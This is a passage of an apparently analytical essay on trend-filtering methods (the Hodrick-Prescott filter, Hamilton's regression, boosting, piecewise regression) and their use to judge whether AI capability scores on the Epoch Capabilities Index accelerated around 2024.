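For every series, Hamilton estimated a noise variance similar to or smaller than the variance of the slope changes. In his slides he summarises the resulting λ as around 1, and Franke and colleagues note that his estimates are all below ten and mostly below one. With λ = 1, the trend hardly differs from the data.

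This result reflects the model's assumptions more than the behavior of output. Because noise in the model has no memory, the model can fit a recession's run of low quarters only by changing the slope of the trend, so the estimated slope changes are large and the estimated λ is small. Hamilton objects that, with λ set to 1,600, the filter isn't optimal even under the one model that could justify it.

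Maximum likelihood also needs a long series. Hodrick fitted a richer model, due to Peter Clark, in which the growth rate drifts and the cycle depends on its own past values. From 289 quarters, he estimated the standard deviation of the quarterly change in growth at 0.021 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.016. The values one standard error below and above that estimate are 0.005 and 0.037, and a λ with the square of the standard deviation in its denominator would differ by a factor of 55 between them.

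Cross-validation replaces the likelihood with a test of prediction. The analyst leaves out one observation, fits the trend to the others with a given λ, and records how far the trend misses the missing point. After doing this for every observation, the analyst adds up the squared misses and repeats the exercise for other values of λ. The best λ has the smallest total. There is no need to refit the trend each time, because the miss at date t equals

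(y_t − τ_t) / (1 − w_t)

where τ_t is the ordinary trend value and w_t is the weight of observation t in it.

The three observations used earlier, 10, 16 and 16, show why sample size matters. If the first is left out, the trend through the other two is a flat line at 16, which misses the first by 6. Leaving out the second and then the third gives misses of 3 and 6, so the squared misses add up to 81. This total is the same for every positive λ, because the trend through two remaining points is always a straight line. Three observations therefore contain no information about λ, and a dozen contain little.

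Cross-validation also assumes independent errors. If an error lasts for several dates, the neighbours of a left-out point share it, so a trend that follows them closely will predict the point well, and cross-validation will choose too small a λ. Carrying an AI record forward from month to month is an extreme case, since most left-out values have an identical neighbour. Leaving out whole blocks of neighbouring dates reduces the problem, but short series don't have enough data for this.

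### Boosting the filter

Phillips and Shi keep λ at 1,600 and choose the number of times to apply the filter. After the first pass, they run the same filter on the remainder, in case it still contains some trend. They add whatever the filter extracts to the trend and repeat the process on the new remainder. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of repeated fitting "boosting".

Each pass leaves outside the trend the same fraction of what the previous pass left there. With λ = 1,600, that fraction is 70% for an eight-year wave, so 49% of the wave is still outside the trend after two passes and 17% after five. Five passes shorten the cut-off from 9.9 years to 6.2. Boosting therefore makes the trend more flexible, much as a smaller λ would, though with somewhat different weights.

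Phillips and Shi offer two rules for when to stop. One applies a unit-root test, which checks for shocks that never fade, to the remainder after each pass. The passes end once the test rejects such shocks at the 5% level. The other rule minimises

R_m / R_1 + ln(n) × p_m / (n − p_1)

Here R_m is the sum of squared remainders after m passes, and n is the number of observations. The quantity p_m is the sum of each observation's weight in its own trend value, and measures how flexible the trend is. Another pass always reduces the first term and increases the second.

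The rules can give considerably different numbers of passes. For yearly Irish output, the unit-root rule gave 19 passes and the formula gave 5. In 5,000 simulated random walks of 100 observations, the unit-root rule stopped after 1.2 passes on average and the formula after 9.5. The mean squared error of the trend was 1.60 with the ordinary filter, 1.50 with the unit-root rule and 0.85 with the formula.

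These errors make boosting look better than it should, because Phillips and Shi defined the true trend in this experiment as the random walk. The unsmoothed data would have had zero error, so any method that smooths less has an advantage. Better evidence comes from two experiments in which they added persistent noise to a random walk and a curved trend. They simulated 1,000 trends in each experiment, with 50 draws of noise per trend. The error fell sharply over the first few passes and then stayed roughly level up to the fortieth.

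Boosting doesn't require independent noise, but it also can't separate persistent noise from a real change in trend. Its theoretical guarantees hold only as the series grows long. Phillips and Shi usefully point out that a fixed λ smooths shorter series too heavily. A ten-year cut-off is two-fifths of a 25-year record but twice the length of a five-year one. In their theory, λ scales with the fourth power of the number of observations, which keeps the cut-off at a constant fraction of the record.

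### Hamilton's case against the filter

Hamilton also objects that the filter creates cycles that were not in the data. His main example is a random walk. Its changes are unpredictable, but what remains after filtering follows a smooth pattern that past values predict well. He showed the effect on American share prices and consumer spending from 1950 to 2016. Their quarterly changes were hard to predict from their own past, but the filtered series were highly predictable from their own past and from each other's.

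The formula for waves explains why. A random walk contains waves of all lengths, and the longest are the strongest. The filter removes the longest waves, so what remains is strongest at an intermediate length P, where 16λ sin⁴(π/P) equals 3. For λ = 1,600, P is 30 quarters, or seven and a half years, so the remainder looks very much like a business cycle.

The filtered trend can also vary when the underlying average growth rate is constant. Hodrick simulated random walks with a constant average growth rate of 0.78% per quarter, the average for US output. The growth rate of the filtered trend had a standard deviation of 0.18 percentage points, so a swing of two standard deviations would take it down to 0.42% or up to 1.14%. Someone could easily mistake a run of unlucky or lucky shocks for a slowdown or an acceleration.

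Hamilton also complains about how the filter handles the latest dates. The ordinary filter gives a nearly flat trend for share prices throughout the 2000s and treats the crash of 2008 as temporary. A one-sided filter, which uses only the data available at each date, gives a trend that falls during the crash. Nobody knew in early 2009 that prices would recover, so a large part of the fall looked permanent. The ordinary filter separates the trend from the crash neatly because it uses later data, which an analyst at the end of a series doesn't have.

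Hamilton proposes a regression instead. For quarterly data it is

y_{t+8} = β_0 + β_1 y_t + β_2 y_{t−1} + β_3 y_{t−2} + β_4 y_{t−3} + error

The fitted value is the trend at date t + 8, and the error is the cycle, the part of output that the regression did not predict from values two or more years old. Hamilton chose two years because recessions and recoveries are the main reason forecasts over that horizon go wrong. The regression gives a stationary cycle for many kinds of trend, including random walks and series with a drifting growth rate, and the analyst doesn't need to know which kind is present.

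The trend from Hamilton's method is far from smooth. For US output, Hodrick found that the trend's quarterly growth has a standard deviation of 1.02 points, more than the average growth rate, compared with 0.26 for the HP trend. Moura (2024), in *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter. A Comment on Hamilton*, adds that Hamilton's trend lags behind the data by construction, and that the two methods produce cycles with very similar dynamics in Hamilton's example. In an earlier working paper, Moura points out that Hamilton's method also has an arbitrary setting, the forecast horizon of the regression.

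### Tests on simulated output

The true trend in real output can't be observed, so the replies to Hamilton rely largely on artificial data. Hodrick designed six series to resemble American output and simulated each one 5,000 times, with 289 quarters per run. He then compared the cycle each method estimated with the true cycle. The table gives results for five of the series, with errors in percent of output.

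| Simulated series | Correlation with true cycle, HP | Correlation, Hamilton | Typical error, HP | Typical error, Hamilton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.66 | 0.98 | 2.06 | 0.63 |
| Constant average growth plus a cycle | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 1.64 |
| Clark's model with drifting growth | 0.65 | 0.51 | 2.13 | 3.17 |
| Growth that falls in two steps | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 1.68 |
| Growth that falls steadily | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 1.62 |

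Hamilton's method does much better on the random walk, and the HP filter does better on the other four. But Hodrick defined the true cycle differently for the random walk. It has no separate cycle, so he used the error of a two-year forecast, which is what Hamilton's regression estimates. For the other series, he used the cycle he had put into the data. When Hodrick judged Clark's model by the forecast definition, Hamilton's method did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.83 against 0.76. For the series with constant average growth, the HP filter did better under both definitions.

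Hodrick also simulated growth that falls in two steps and compared the estimated and true growth rates of the trend. The correlation was 0.89 for the HP filter and 0.20 for Hamilton's method. This favours the HP filter for questions about the pace of growth, provided the steps are far apart. In the simulation, each growth rate lasted about 96 quarters.

In a more elaborate test, Franke and colleagues simulated 60 years of quarterly output 1,000 times, with trend growth of 5%, 3.5% and 2% in successive 20-year periods. The cycle combined a wave of nine and a half years, a smaller one of about seven years, and some short-lived noise. In one version the trend also took random steps. They adjusted the simulations to match the variability and persistence of growth in American corporate output.

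Franke and colleagues measured the distance between the estimated and true trends as a fraction of the size of the cycle. A value above 1 means that the raw data would have been a better estimate of the trend. When the true trend included random steps, the median distance was 1.21 for Hamilton's method, 0.47 for the HP filter with λ = 1,600, and 0.30 for the HP filter with λ = 12,016. Without random steps, it was 1.16 for Hamilton's method, 0.44 for the HP filter with λ = 1,600, and 0.20 for the HP filter with λ = 18,736.

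The gain from a larger λ depends on the assumed cycle. A wave of nine and a half years is close to the cut-off for λ = 1,600, so the standard filter puts almost half of it into the trend. A larger λ corrects this, but choosing one for that reason requires already knowing that the wave is a cycle. Franke and colleagues took the cycle length from recent research on hours worked and hiring, and the larger values of λ from their own earlier recommendations. They also left out the first and last year of each simulation to limit the end-point problem, so their results do not cover the dates that matter most for judging current progress.

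*The boosted HP filter is more general than you might think* (Mei, Phillips and Shi, 2022) compares the ordinary and boosted filters with a regression on the previous four quarters, using data on American output from 1959 to early 2022. Output collapsed in the second quarter of 2020, during the Covid recession. The regression's trend fell one quarter later, just as output was recovering, so the estimated cycle jumped to a record high in the third quarter. Neither filter produced this false boom. However, the regression forecasts one quarter ahead, so this is not a direct test of Hamilton's two-year version. Phillips and Shi's simulations have the same limitation.

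Hodrick also used the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of potential output, the level that the economy could sustain without rising inflation. The office builds it from trends in labour, capital and productivity in different sectors. The gap between actual output and this estimate has a correlation of 0.75 with the HP cycle and 0.68 with Hamilton's. The added economic detail did not remove the end-point problem, because the office also revises its trend with hindsight. Between early 2007 and 2009, it cut its estimate for 2015 by 4.5% and its figures for past years by about 1%.

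Hodrick concludes that the method should depend on what the analyst believes about the series, and that the HP filter is the better choice for output if growth changes slowly. This seems right, although the data are little help in checking that belief. He generated 5,000 series from Clark's model, in which the growth rate wanders by design, and applied a standard test for wandering growth. The test wrongly rejected wandering growth every time, even with 289 observations.

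### A short series with no known cycle

Half-yearly AI scores from March 2023 to September 2026 would make eight observations. For half-yearly data, the fourth-power rule gives λ = 100, which preserves the ten-year cut-off from business-cycle research. That cut-off is almost three times the length of the AI record. No comparable research shows how long temporary fluctuations in AI progress last, so there is no reason to borrow the ten-year figure.

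Eight observations are also too few to estimate λ reliably by likelihood, cross-validation or either of the stopping rules. Hamilton's regression needs even more data. It has five coefficients, and with a two-year horizon and four past values, only one of the eight dates would have a complete set of inputs. His choice of horizon also comes from the business cycle.

Hodrick and Prescott's reasoning is easier to transfer, because published uncertainty ranges give some idea of the noise. If the standard error of a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index is 2 points, a λ of 100 implies a typical slope change of 0.2 points per half-year, such as a change in the annual pace from 14 points to 14.4. An analyst who considers a change from 14 to 16 typical should use a slope change of 1 point per half-year, which gives λ = (2 ÷ 1)² = 4 and a cut-off of 4.3 years. If the noise should also include the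 variation between stronger and weaker releases, both this λ and this cut-off are too low.

Eight observations give little basis for choosing between such judgements, so it makes sense to calculate the trend for a range of λ and to state the cut-off for each value in months or years. An apparent acceleration that shows up only in a narrow range of λ is weak evidence. An analyst can also simulate many random walks with a constant average pace and the same number of observations, filter them with the same λ, and count how often their trends speed up by as much as the trend in the actual data.

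## The Epoch Capabilities Index put through the filter

No published study appears to apply the HP filter to AI benchmark scores, so the calculation below is an illustration. It uses seven values of the ECI frontier from June 2023 to June 2026.

### Trends and smoothing in published work on AI scores

Researchers who remove a time trend from benchmark scores have done so by fitting straight lines. Krakauer fitted a line of score against release date for each of five benchmarks, to find out whether models that do well on one benchmark do well on the others for reasons beyond being newer. The lines accounted for between 47% (GSM8K) and 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in scores, and their slopes ranged from 9 percentage points a year on MMLU to 34 on MATH. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.82 in the raw scores and 0.71 after removing the lines, so release dates explain only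 a small part of the correlation. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) makes a similar adjustment, and for some models also adjusts for the computing power used in training. A straight line works for this purpose, but it assumes a constant pace of improvement, so it can't show whether the pace changed.

*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (Barr, 2026), a framework for estimating how much companies could gain from AI, contains the nearest thing to a smoothed AI index. One of the framework's inputs is a weighted sum of the best published scores on seven benchmarks, which Barr smooths exponentially with a weight of 0.5 on the latest value. The raw index rose from 0.520 in 2022 to 0.748 in 2024, and smoothing lowers the end-of-2024 value to 0.741.

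This is a reduction of less than 1%. On a steadily rising series, a weight of 0.5 puts the smoothed value one period behind. The 0.007 reduction equals about three weeks' growth at the average pace of those two years, so either the index is updated very often or the raw scores had almost stopped rising by late 2024. The reduction is also hard to check, because Barr sets the baseline of 1.00 at GPT-3 in 2020 in one place and at early 2024 in another. Smoothing has a much larger effect on sparse data. With the half-yearly ECI values below, the same weight gives 155.3 for June 2026, when the record was 162.5.

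### Seven values from eighteen records

| End of | Record-holder | ECI | Gain in half-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | |
| December 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | 0 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 4.2 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 12.7 |
| June 2025 | o3-pro | 148.0 | 5.3 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.7 | 6.7 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 7.8 |

The filter needs equally spaced data, but models are released at irregular intervals. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the leading model on the index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks. In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, 18 models held the record at some point up to June 2026. The half-yearly grid includes six of them. A monthly grid would include more, but most of its values for 2023 would repeat GPT-4's score.

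Even the half-yearly grid has one such copy, because no model beat GPT-4 during 2023.

The last value comes from the September edition, and the others come from earlier ones. An analyst who writes down each record as it happens will mix editions in the same way. In the July table, GPT-5.5 Pro still led Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0. Older gains also change between editions. The gap between o1 and o3-pro was 6.5 points in Epoch AI's analysis of data up to December 2025, but is 4.8 points in the September table.

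### How much the pace rose depends on λ

The next table shows the slope of the HP trend in each half-year, in points per year. The last column gives the slope in the first half of 2026 divided by the slope in the second half of 2023.

| λ | Late 2023 | Early 2024 | Late 2024 | Early 2025 | Late 2025 | Early 2026 | Last ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the data) | 0 | 8.4 | 25.4 | 10.6 | 13.4 | 15.6 | – |
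| 0.1 | 1.4 | 9.9 | 20.8 | 13.6 | 13.3 | 15.0 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 10.7 | 15.2 | 14.9 | 14.6 | 14.7 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 11.7 | 13.6 | 14.2 | 14.5 | 14.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 11.6 | 12.3 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 14.0 | 14.2 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 13.1 | 13.1 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 1.0 |
| Straight line | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 1.0 |

The pace of progress more than doubles with λ = 1, rises by about a fifth with λ = 10, and hardly rises at all with λ = 100, the value that the fourth-power rule gives for half-yearly data. With λ = 1, the pace peaks in late 2024 and then falls slightly, but with λ = 10 it is still rising in 2026, so someone who looked only at the λ = 10 trend might conclude that the acceleration is continuing.

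None of these settings is obviously wrong. If the noise in a score has a standard deviation of 2 points, the assumed typical change in the annual pace from one half-year to the next is 4 points for λ = 1, 1.3 points for λ = 10 and 0.4 points for λ = 100. Readers who think a new training method can change the pace within months will prefer λ = 1, while those who think the pace follows slow growth in investment and computing power will prefer λ = 10 or λ = 100. The grid covers only three years, and the cut-off is 3 years for λ = 1 and 5.5 years for λ = 10.

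The first and last rates at λ = 1 are close to Epoch AI's separate estimates of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. This agreement isn't a good reason to choose λ = 1, because an analyst who picks the setting that gives the expected answer learns nothing from the filter.

Cross-validation is also inconclusive. The sum of squared errors is 117 for the straight line, 116 for λ = 10, 112 for λ = 1 and 76 for λ = 0.1. This favours the least smoothing, but more than half of each sum comes from the first value, which is identical to the second.

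At this scale, even the way the formula is written affects the result. *Multiple change point detection based on Hodrick-Prescott and l_1 filtering method* (2025) puts a factor of ½ before the sum of squared distances, as some software may also do, so its λ = 1 has the effect of λ = 2 here. With that setting, the pace rises from 8.7 to 14.8 points a year, a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.1.

### The jump in late 2024

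The record rose by 12.7 points in the second half of 2024, far more than in any other half-year. The λ = 1 trend turns this into a gradual rise.

| | Jun 2023 | Dec 2023 | Jun 2024 | Dec 2024 | Jun 2025 | Dec 2025 | Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | 125.8 | 125.8 | 130.0 | 142.7 | 148.0 | 154.7 | 162.5 |
| Trend, λ = 1 | 123.9 | 127.4 | 132.7 | 140.3 | 147.8 | 155.0 | 162.4 |

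The trend rose by 7.6 points in late 2024 and by 7.4 in early 2025, when the record rose by only 5.3. It also rose by 3.5 points in the second half of 2023, when no model beat GPT-4. By June 2024 it was 2.7 points above the record, and in December it was 2.4 points below it.

A series that is flat except for a 12.7-point jump in late 2024 shows the effect of the jump in isolation. With λ = 1, its trend rises at 4.0, 6.5, 9.8, 5.9, 2.3 and 0.9 points a year in the six half-years. Only 38% of the jump lands in the half-year in which it happened. The trend looks like a year of acceleration followed by a long slowdown, although the series has neither.

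This artificial series rises faster in its first half-year than in its last, so the jump alone can't explain why the real trend ends at twice its initial pace. That result comes mainly from the slow start, with a gain of just 4.2 points in the year to June 2024.

The jump may not have been a single event. In the September table, o1-mini raised the record from 130.0 to 136.6 in September 2024, and o1 raised it to 142.7 in December. The grid merges these two steps because both fall in the same half-year. Ho and colleagues point out that real accelerations may be more continuous than a model with one breakpoint allows. If so, a gradual trend would be less of a mistake. Barr goes further and assumes that the frontier advances continuously and predictably, but says a rapid breakthrough in model design could invalidate this assumption. The first reasoning models may have been such a breakthrough.

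### Other grids

Some other ways of making the grid change the result as much as changing λ does. In the table below, λ is always 1.

| Grid | Late 2023 | Early 2026 | Last ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 6.9 | 14.7 | 2.1 |
| September 2026 edition for all values | 6.6 | 14.9 | 2.3 |
| July edition's record (161.3) as the last value | 7.0 | 13.6 | 2.0 |
| Values interpolated between records | 7.0 | 14.3 | 2.0 |
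| o1 released two weeks later | 5.4 | 16.3 | 3.0 |
| End of March and September | 3.5 | 15.3 | 4.4 |

The last row uses a grid that starts and ends three months earlier, so its two rates cover the half-years ending in September 2023 and March 2026.

Mixing editions makes little difference. The September edition gives 126.2, 126.2, 130.0, 142.7, 147.5, 155.1 and 162.5, which raises the ratio only from 2.1 to 2.3. The choice of the last value matters somewhat more for the current pace. Lowering that value by 1.2 points reduces the estimate for early 2026 by 1.2 points a year.

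An alternative to carrying records forward is to interpolate between them along a straight line. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses both methods on daily values, and says that interpolation keeps more frequent releases from looking like faster progress. Interpolation makes little difference on the half-yearly grid. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by only 0.3 points in the September edition, so the line between them is almost flat. Interpolation also needs the next record, which doesn't exist yet for the latest date, so the last value in that row is carried forward.

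The ratio is most sensitive to the dates. OpenAI released o1 on 17 December 2024. If it had come out in early January, the value for December 2024 would have been o1-mini's 136.6, and the ratio would have been 3.0. Moving the grid to the end of March and September gives 126.2, 126.2, 126.5, 136.6, 144.6, 150.0 and 158.6. The ratio is then 4.4, partly because this window includes all of GPT-4's first year and leaves out the spring of 2026. At λ = 10 the same move raises the ratio only from 1.2 to 1.5. Stronger smoothing therefore makes the ratio less sensitive to dates, but it also flattens any real change.

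### Revisions to the pace of late 2024

At the end of 2024 an analyst would have had four values: 125.8, 125.8, 130.0 and 142.7. With λ = 10, the trend through them rises by 11.6 points a year in the second half of 2024. Later values raised that estimate each time:

| Data up to | Pace in late 2024, λ = 10 | Pace in late 2024, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 11.6 | 15.4 |
| June 2025 | 12.8 | 15.3 |
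| December 2025 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| June 2026 | 13.3 | 15.2 |

The λ = 10 trend of December 2024 would have reached 145.3 by June 2025. The actual record was 148.0, so the filter revised the earlier slopes upwards. The slope estimate for late 2023 also rose as data arrived, from 10.4 to 11.6. Because both rates rose, the ratio between them changed less than either rate did.

The λ = 1 column looks more reliable partly because of luck. Extending the December 2024 trend by six months gave 148.1, almost exactly the actual record in June 2025. If no model had beaten o1 by then, the estimated growth rate for late 2024 would have fallen from 15.4 to 12.7 points a year.

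*Forecasting on the Accuracy-Timeliness Frontier* (2026) uses a one-sided HP filter to estimate the current trend in US output. A one-sided series would exaggerate the acceleration on the ECI grid. An analyst who recorded the latest pace at λ = 10 every half-year from December 2024 would have written down 11.6, 13.0, 13.5 and 14.2. With all the data now available, the figures for the same half-years are 13.3, 13.8, 14.0 and 14.2.

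The estimate of 14.2 for early 2026 has not yet been revised. The λ = 10 trend projects 168.9 for December 2026. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 in Lee's comparison, so the estimate will fall unless a better model comes out or Astra's index score rises by the end of the year.

### What seven points can establish

With λ = 1, the pace in early 2026 is 7.8 points a year higher than in late 2023. Because the filter is a weighted average, this difference is a simple sum of the seven values:

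last pace − first pace = y_1 − 0.25y_2 − 0.5y_3 − 0.5y_4 − 0.5y_5 − 0.25y_6 + y_7

An error of 1 point in the last value changes the difference by 1 point a year. The same error in GPT-4's score changes it by 0.75, since that score is both y_1 and y_2. These two scores are among the least precise on the grid. If errors are independent across models, the standard error of the difference is about 3.0 points a year, based on the 90% intervals in the September table. A measured difference of 7.8 would then be rare if the true difference were zero.

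Even without measurement error, progress with a constant average pace can appear to accelerate if it comes in uneven steps, as in a random walk with drift. The six half-yearly gains have a mean of 6.1 points and a standard deviation of 4.2. If each gain were an independent draw from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, the difference between the last and first pace at λ = 1 would have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 7.6 points a year. A difference of 7.8 or more would occur in about 15% of such series.

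The same calculation for λ = 10 gives a standard deviation of 3.0 for an observed difference of 2.6, and a chance of about 19% that noise alone would produce a difference at least that large. The evidence for a speed-up is almost equally weak at both settings, even though the pace doubles in one trend and rises by a fifth in the other. This is because a larger λ shrinks both the measured acceleration and those that arise by chance. The percentages are rough, since six gains give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. If the pace really did change, that change also inflates the estimate of 4.2 and makes the chance look too high.

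The record rose by 4.2 points in the year to June 2024, 18.0 in the next year and 14.5 in the year after that. The increase from 4.2 to 18.0 is more than four times its standard error, so it is clear even without a filter that the index rose faster in the second year than in the first. The fall from 18.0 to 14.5 is within one standard error. These seven values therefore neither show nor rule out further acceleration after mid-2025.

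Comparing gains between 126 and 130 with gains between 148 and 163 also relies on the ECI being linear. The essay *General capability* questions this and compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in ability as the step from 85 to 100.

Seven values are also too few to distinguish a lasting change of pace from a one-off jump with much confidence. If we leave out the second half of 2024, the record rose by 4.2 points a year before the jump and 13.2 points a year after it. This suggests the pace changed as well as the level, but the earlier figure comes from just two half-years, and the record did not move in one of them.

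## Did AI progress speed up in 2024?

The HP filter allows only gradual changes of slope, so it spread the steep rise of late 2024 over the neighbouring half-years. Piecewise regression instead joins two straight lines at a sharp bend and estimates when the bend occurred. With this method, Epoch AI found that the frontier of its index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that.

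### One bend in a straight line

The fitted curve is

y = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)

Here t is the release date and T is the date of the break. The last term is zero up to T, so the line rises by b points a year before the break and by b + c points a year after it. The two segments meet at T, so the line can change slope there but can't jump to a new level.

For a known T, ordinary least squares gives a, b and c. To find T, Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the release dates, fitted the curve for each, and kept the date with the smallest sum of squared errors. It used data from 17 models that set a record between December 2021 and November 2025. The index normally starts in 2023, but Epoch AI relaxed its usual requirements to include older models with few scores.

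The best-fitting breakpoint was 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85, which Epoch AI rounds up to a 90% acceleration. By November 2025 the fitted line was 11.5 points above an extension of the earlier slope. Luck in the record scores can't explain much of that gap, because doubling the number of equally good models adds less than a point to the record.

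### Whether the break earns its extra parameters

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it becomes straight when c is zero. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) therefore charges for each parameter. If errors are independent and normally distributed,

BIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + k × ln(n)

where n is the number of observations, k the number of parameters and RSS the sum of squared errors. The curve with the lower BIC wins. The AIC, which Krakauer used to compare curves, charges 2 per parameter instead of ln(n).

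For the 17 records in Epoch AI's table, the straight line has two parameters and an RSS of 237. The bent line adds two parameters, the change in slope and the break date, and has an RSS of 138. The better fit lowers the first term of the BIC by about 9.2, and the extra parameters raise the second by 2 × ln(17), or 5.7, so the bent line's BIC is lower by about 3.5. With 17 observations, a break has to remove at least 28% of the squared error to lower the BIC, and this one removes 42%.

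Epoch AI converts the difference into a Bayes factor of 5.7, meaning the data are 5.7 times as probable under the bent line as under the straight one. Someone who thought both lines equally likely beforehand would now give the bent line a probability of 85%.

A penalty for just one extra parameter is probably too small, because searching thousands of dates gives many chances to find one that fits the noise. Adding a penalty for one more parameter would cut the lead from 3.5 to 0.7. The errors also aren't independent, because a record that is too high by luck delays the next one.

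Epoch AI also drew 2,000 random samples of 17 records from the original 17, with repeats allowed. The bent line scored better on AIC in 90% of them and on BIC in about 80%. These shares also somewhat overstate the case for the bent line, because each sample contains only about 11 different models on average but the formulas count 17 observations, which favors the more flexible line.

Similar resampling gave a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the slopes. The interval for the break date runs from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024, so it ends before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024.

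### The weight of a few early models

Only five of the 17 records date from before 2024, and four of those five fall within 97 days of each other in the winter of 2021–22. Their scores are also very uncertain. The 90% interval is 82 to 110 for DeepMind's Gopher, the first of them, and 115 to 133 for GPT-4. Epoch AI advises caution with the scores from before 2023, but says its conclusions don't change substantially without them.

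A recalculation from the same table suggests that the result depends heavily on which model comes first. The break search below follows Epoch AI's rule, and the slopes are in points per year.

| First record in the series | Records | Slope before | Slope after | Squared error removed by the break | Lower BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, December 2021 | 17 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 42% | Bent line |
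| LLaMA-65B, February 2023 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 13% | Straight line |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 13 | under 2 | 16 | 80% | Bent line |

Meta released LLaMA-65B 18 days before GPT-4, and it scored 17 points lower. If the series starts with LLaMA-65B, the early pace includes the jump to GPT-4, and adding a break doesn't improve the fit enough to justify the extra parameters. If the series starts with GPT-4, the early pace covers the year in which no model beat GPT-4, and the evidence for a break looks overwhelming. Starting with GPT-4 is easier to defend because LLaMA-65B was well below the best model of its time (GPT-3.5 had scored 119 a year earlier, compared with LLaMA-65B's 109). But the slope before the break then depends on little more than GPT-4's score.

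The pace after the break is between 15 and 16 points a year in every row, so most of the uncertainty about the speed-up is about how slow progress was before the break.

### A trial on invented data

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly this kind of analysis would detect a real acceleration. They simulated data in which capabilities rose in a straight line until a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, and then rose twice as fast. The initial rate was 0.55 units a year on the paper's own scale, or about 13 ECI points a year. The difficulty of new benchmarks rose at this initial rate throughout.

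In Ho and colleagues' example settings, 600 models appeared over ten years, and each took a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. They discarded scores outside a range such as 5% to 95%, because such scores are weak evidence of ability. They then estimated capabilities from the remaining scores alone, fitted a bent line with an unknown break date to the frontier, and counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the slopes passed a threshold.

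With moderate noise, Ho and colleagues detected a doubled pace two to three months after it began. Noise had the largest effect on this delay. Raising noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did (a tenth, according to the paper's appendix). This modest difference makes sense, because the models that speed up soon make up the whole frontier. The size of the acceleration mattered little. Fourfold and eightfold accelerations took about as long to detect as a doubling.

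The delay of two to three months is probably too short for real data. In the example settings, models scatter randomly around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.05 units, or about 1.2 ECI points, so nearly all of the 60 models a year are close to the frontier. In reality, only six models set a record in 2025, so three months of data would contain one or two new records.

The test also raises many false alarms. In histories without any acceleration, Ho and colleagues still detected one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. If an analyst put the probability of an acceleration at 20% before running the test, an alarm would raise it only to about 40%, even if the test never missed a real acceleration. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for closer examination.

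The same procedure, applied to real scores from 2023 onwards, put the break in April 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a ratio of 1.95. This is just below the procedure's threshold of 2 for detecting an acceleration, though the difference is negligible. Adding about 100 older benchmark results lowered the ratio to around 1.7 and moved the break to the middle of 2024.

### Eight curves and four measures

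Comparing a straight line with a bent one can't show whether progress sped up at a particular moment or has been speeding up all along. Epoch AI therefore compared eight curves on four measures of capability in April 2026.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate a and b for reasoning models and others | Constant within each type |
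| Piecewise linear | A straight line, or a bent one if BIC favours it | Changes at most once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Keeps rising, faster for a larger p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b / (t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at date t₀ |

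Epoch AI restricted the last five curves to a constant or rising pace. Only the reasoning split and the piecewise line could have shown a slowdown, so the analysis mainly compares steady progress with different kinds of acceleration.

The four measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics scores, and an index based on the programming benchmark WeirdML V2. Epoch AI built the last two with the same kind of item response model as the ECI, but fitted the model to results on individual questions. It extended the ECI series back to March 2022 by adding GPT-3.5.

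Epoch AI also prepared each dataset in four ways. One version kept only models that set a record when they came out. Another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record, which avoids selecting models for lucky scores. The other two were daily series, one with records carried forward and one with interpolated values. Epoch AI reports that its main conclusions hold for all four.

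Epoch AI compared the curves by how well they forecast ECI scores. It fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured the curve's error on the scores of the following months. It then added one more observation to the training data and repeated the process until the data ran out. This method, called expanding-window cross-validation, penalises needless flexibility without a formula like the BIC, because a curve that fits noise will forecast badly. Epoch AI recorded the errors over several horizons and chose six months as the main one before looking at the results.

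To compare curves that performed about equally well, Epoch AI removed single observations, or a tenth of the days at a time, and checked whether the best curve changed. It also counted a curve among the best performers if it beat the overall best curve in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch AI calls this an approximate technique, not a formal test.

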